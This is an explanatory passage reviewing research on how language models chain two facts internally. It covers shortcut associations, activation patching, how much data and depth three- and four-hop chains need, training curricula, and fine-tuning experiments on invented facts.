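In the trained model, the relation rows only select a type of answer. The row for "capital of" raises the scores of all capitals equally, so the choice between Austin and Sacramento depends on the row for Dallas. But no training example requires the model to link Dallas to Austin.

The link comes from a bias in training. The full table of scores $W$ is the product of two matrices, the embeddings and the output weights. When gradient descent trains such a product, it tends towards a solution with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This favours low-rank tables, in which different rows share the same patterns. In the limit, training solves

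$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|_*^2$$

subject to the condition that the correct answer to every training example leads each alternative by at least 1.

A simplified table with one city shows the effect. Let the rows be Dallas and Texas, and let the columns be the scores for "Texas" and "Austin":

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ y & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|W\|_* = \sqrt{4 + (x - y)^2} \quad \text{if } xy \le 1$$

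The two ones come from the single facts. Without the identity bridge, training doesn't fix $x$ or $y$. The norm has its minimum value of 2 whenever they are equal, including when both are 0, so minimising it doesn't favour a link from Dallas to Austin. The identity bridge requires the input "Texas" to give a high score to the output "Texas". If this sets $y = 1$, the norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$ but only 2 at $x = 1$. The solution with the smallest norm now gives Dallas a high score for "Austin".

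Lin and colleagues prove a full version of this for a complexity of 1. The simple model answers every two-hop question correctly when it has the identity bridge and enough entities, but answers them all incorrectly without the bridge.

The simple model can't be chaining facts, because it adds all its scores in one step and never computes "Texas" first. It has learned a direct association from Dallas to Austin, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. This would also explain why complexity causes trouble. If Dallas leads to both Austin and Washington, its row has to favour both. The row for "state containing" is the same for every city, so it can't determine which of the two the model should choose for Dallas.

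They think GPT-2 does much the same, because its accuracy falls along with the simple model's and its scores show similar patterns. Both observations are indirect evidence, because two models can fail on the same tasks for different reasons, and the theory leaves out most of what attention does in a real transformer.

In the simple model, a shortcut forms even though Dallas and Austin never appear together in training. The filter that Yang, Kassner and colleagues used would not remove it, so a correct answer that passes the filter could still come from a shortcut.

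### What a successful patch proves here

Lin and colleagues ran the same patch on models trained with and without the identity bridge. If the patch succeeds, the model answers "Austin" when the hidden state from "Dallas, state containing" replaces "Texas" before "capital of". This would show that the hidden state can serve as "Texas" in that prompt, but not that the model uses it this way when it answers the two-hop question. The patch moves the hidden state to a different position and prompt, and the model might answer the two-hop question through a direct link from Dallas.

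The patch may not even show that the state represents Texas. If training has linked Dallas directly to Austin, the inserted state may already favour "Austin", and "capital of" only has to select a capital. Their main dataset can't distinguish between these explanations because it has only one second relation, so each bridge entity has just one answer.

A dataset with several second relations would help. As with the earlier motto prompt, a hidden state that encodes Texas should produce "Friendship" when placed before "motto of". To test whether the model uses the hidden state in the two-hop question, a researcher would need to keep that question and insert a hidden state that encodes California. Ye and colleagues' patch makes both checks, because it inserts the hidden state into a two-hop question with a different second relation. Applying this patch to a model trained with the identity bridge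 would be a good test of Lin and colleagues' shortcut explanation.

The failed patch led to a specific change in the training data, and that change worked. But this doesn't prove the diagnosis was right, because the new examples may have taught the model a shortcut instead of helping it complete the chain.

Training settings also affect which solution the model finds. When Lin and colleagues started GPT-2 from smaller random weights or used stronger weight decay, it recovered much of the lost accuracy on complex tasks. The states for "Dallas, state containing" and "Texas" also moved closer together across the layers. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns to associate the first hop with the bridge entity, rather than relying only on a shortcut. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can show that the states are similar but not whether the model uses them to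 answer.

### Three and four hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025; not the *CaKE* group) measured how much data a model needs for longer chains. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 relations, such as "instructor". The training data included every individual fact and some of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?".

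For two hops, they used 20,000 questions. For three and four hops, they increased the number in steps until the model answered at least 80% of new questions correctly:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy rose from 6.3% with 1,000,000 four-hop questions to 100% with 2,000,000. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in the number of questions needed as exponential, but the share of possible questions needed falls as the chains get longer, so the model has to generalise further. They didn't look for the smallest sufficient number of two-hop questions, so the share needed for two hops may be lower than 50%.

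The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the length of the chain. Allowing only one relation in each of the first two hops of a four-hop question reduces the number of possible questions to 40,000, the same as for two-hop questions. With that restriction, 20,000 questions were enough.

Longer chains also need more layers. On a smaller version of the task, a two-layer model answered 31% of two-hop questions and a three-layer model 96%. For four hops, accuracy was 38% with three layers and 95% with five. Yao and colleagues prove that depth must grow in proportion to the number of hops under certain assumptions, but the bound is very loose:

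$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ the number of hops, $p$ the bits of precision, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so for four hops the bound doesn't require a second layer. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem for the claim that small models need depth.

To see how the trained model handles four hops, Yao and colleagues patched the last token, using donors that differed in only one entity of the chain. When they tested a bridge entity, the final answer stayed the same, so a fall in the probability of the correct answer can't come from inserting a different final answer. Replacing the first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities in deeper layers, so the model apparently works through the chain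 one hop at a time.

The model did all this at the last token, whereas Ye and colleagues found the bridge entity at the first relation. Question format probably explains part of the difference. Ye and colleagues put the starting entity first, so the model can complete the first hop before it reads the second relation. Yao and colleagues put the entity after all the relations, as in the Dallas prompt.

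### The same ability, formed in a different order

Yao and colleagues also tried a curriculum, in which the model trains on two-hop questions first, then adds three-hop and finally four-hop questions. The model then needed 100,000 four-hop questions to reach 100% accuracy, a twentieth of the original number, plus 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions. When it trained on the same questions mixed together from the start, its accuracy on four-hop questions was 3.7%. Both runs had the same total number of training steps, so the difference came from the order and timing of the questions.

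They then patched checkpoints from two of the runs. In the model trained on 2,000,000 four-hop questions without a curriculum, the effects of the first three entities in the chain appeared together around step 17,000, whereas in the curriculum model they appeared one after another. Both models learned to answer four-hop questions perfectly. Patching only the finished models would not have revealed that one had built the chain in stages.

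This is a rare case in which researchers changed the training and then used patching to track the result, but the comparison has limits. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they would miss smaller differences in timing. In the curriculum run, Yao and colleagues tested each new bridge entity only once training included questions long enough to need it, so some of the order was inevitable. The two runs also used very different amounts of four-hop data. Patching the mixed-question run too would help show whether its accuracy is low because it failed to build the early hops.

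### How far the toy results carry over

These experiments use invented facts and mostly small models, which are trained differently from commercial language models. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that the models in studies such as those by Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues learn to predict only the answer to each question, whereas a language model learns to predict every token, including ones that the preceding text doesn't determine. After "Dallas's state's", for example, the next word could be "capital", "motto" or many others.

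To test whether this matters, Zhang and Chen designed models that run the same four layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second round as if it were an input token. When they trained their most reliable design only on answers, it learned to answer nearly all questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example, and it kept this ability. When they trained the same design on every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the seed. During the decline, the model still recalled both single facts, but the second hop stopped working. A standard eight-layer transformer answered almost none of these questions with either training method.

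So a path that forms in a toy model may not last under more realistic training. But training on every token doesn't always prevent chaining. Yao and colleagues also trained on every token, and their models learned to chain familiar facts. They found that the amount of data needed grew in a similar way when they started from a pretrained GPT-2 or trained versions with up to 770 million parameters.

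Researchers can teach a large model new facts more easily than they can remove a fact from its training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about people's spouses and the cities where those spouses were born. The training data included two-hop questions about 450 couples, but only the single facts about another 243. All the models learned the single facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on the 243 couples.

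Balesni, Korbak and Evans tried two ways to help Llama answer two-hop questions. They trained its earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second, so that the facts would be in the right order. This barely helped. If order were the only problem, about half of the facts should be in the right order by chance. They also trained an intermediate layer to represent the bridge entity. The model learned this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether a correct bridge entity would have been enough.

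The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also sometimes succeeded when only one fact was new. For instance, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written steps, averaged over 17 sets of facts. It recalled the real fact needed for the second hop only about 65% of the time, which limits the score it could reach.

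Balesni, Korbak and Evans conclude that language models can definitely chain facts internally, because nobody could have written about the invented person and the creator of Scala together. Lin and colleagues' analysis gives some reason for doubt, because training on single facts was enough to create a direct link to the answer in their simple model. They also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and used prompts that left out the first relation, as in "The capital of Dallas is". The probability of the correct answer to these prompts increased for questions the models learned to answer, but only slightly for questions they still got wrong. Lin and colleagues see this as evidence of a direct link. But a model might guess the missing relation and then chain the facts as usual, so this result doesn't settle whether models chain facts either. Replacing the state for Scala with one for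 Python while the model answers the question would be a better test.

The results with one new fact resemble what Ye and colleagues found. The new fact was always the first hop, and the second hop used a fact that had appeared in many contexts during pretraining. The models failed when the second hop was also new. Balesni, Korbak and Evans also suggest that a bridge entity learned as an output may not work as an input, which is close to Lin and colleagues' diagnosis. The difficulty of using a new fact for the second hop therefore probably carries over to pretrained models, at least after fine-tuning, though the particular layers, ratios and amounts of data probably don't. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large models.

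The comparison suggests an experiment in which a researcher fine-tunes a model on an invented fact about a real entity, such as a new state bird for Texas, and then asks for the bird of the state containing Dallas. The first hop, from Dallas to Texas, would use a familiar fact, and the second would use the invented one. If the toy results carry over, the model should do much worse than it did on the questions about Scala, unless its training also includes examples about other Texan cities that use the new fact as the second hop.
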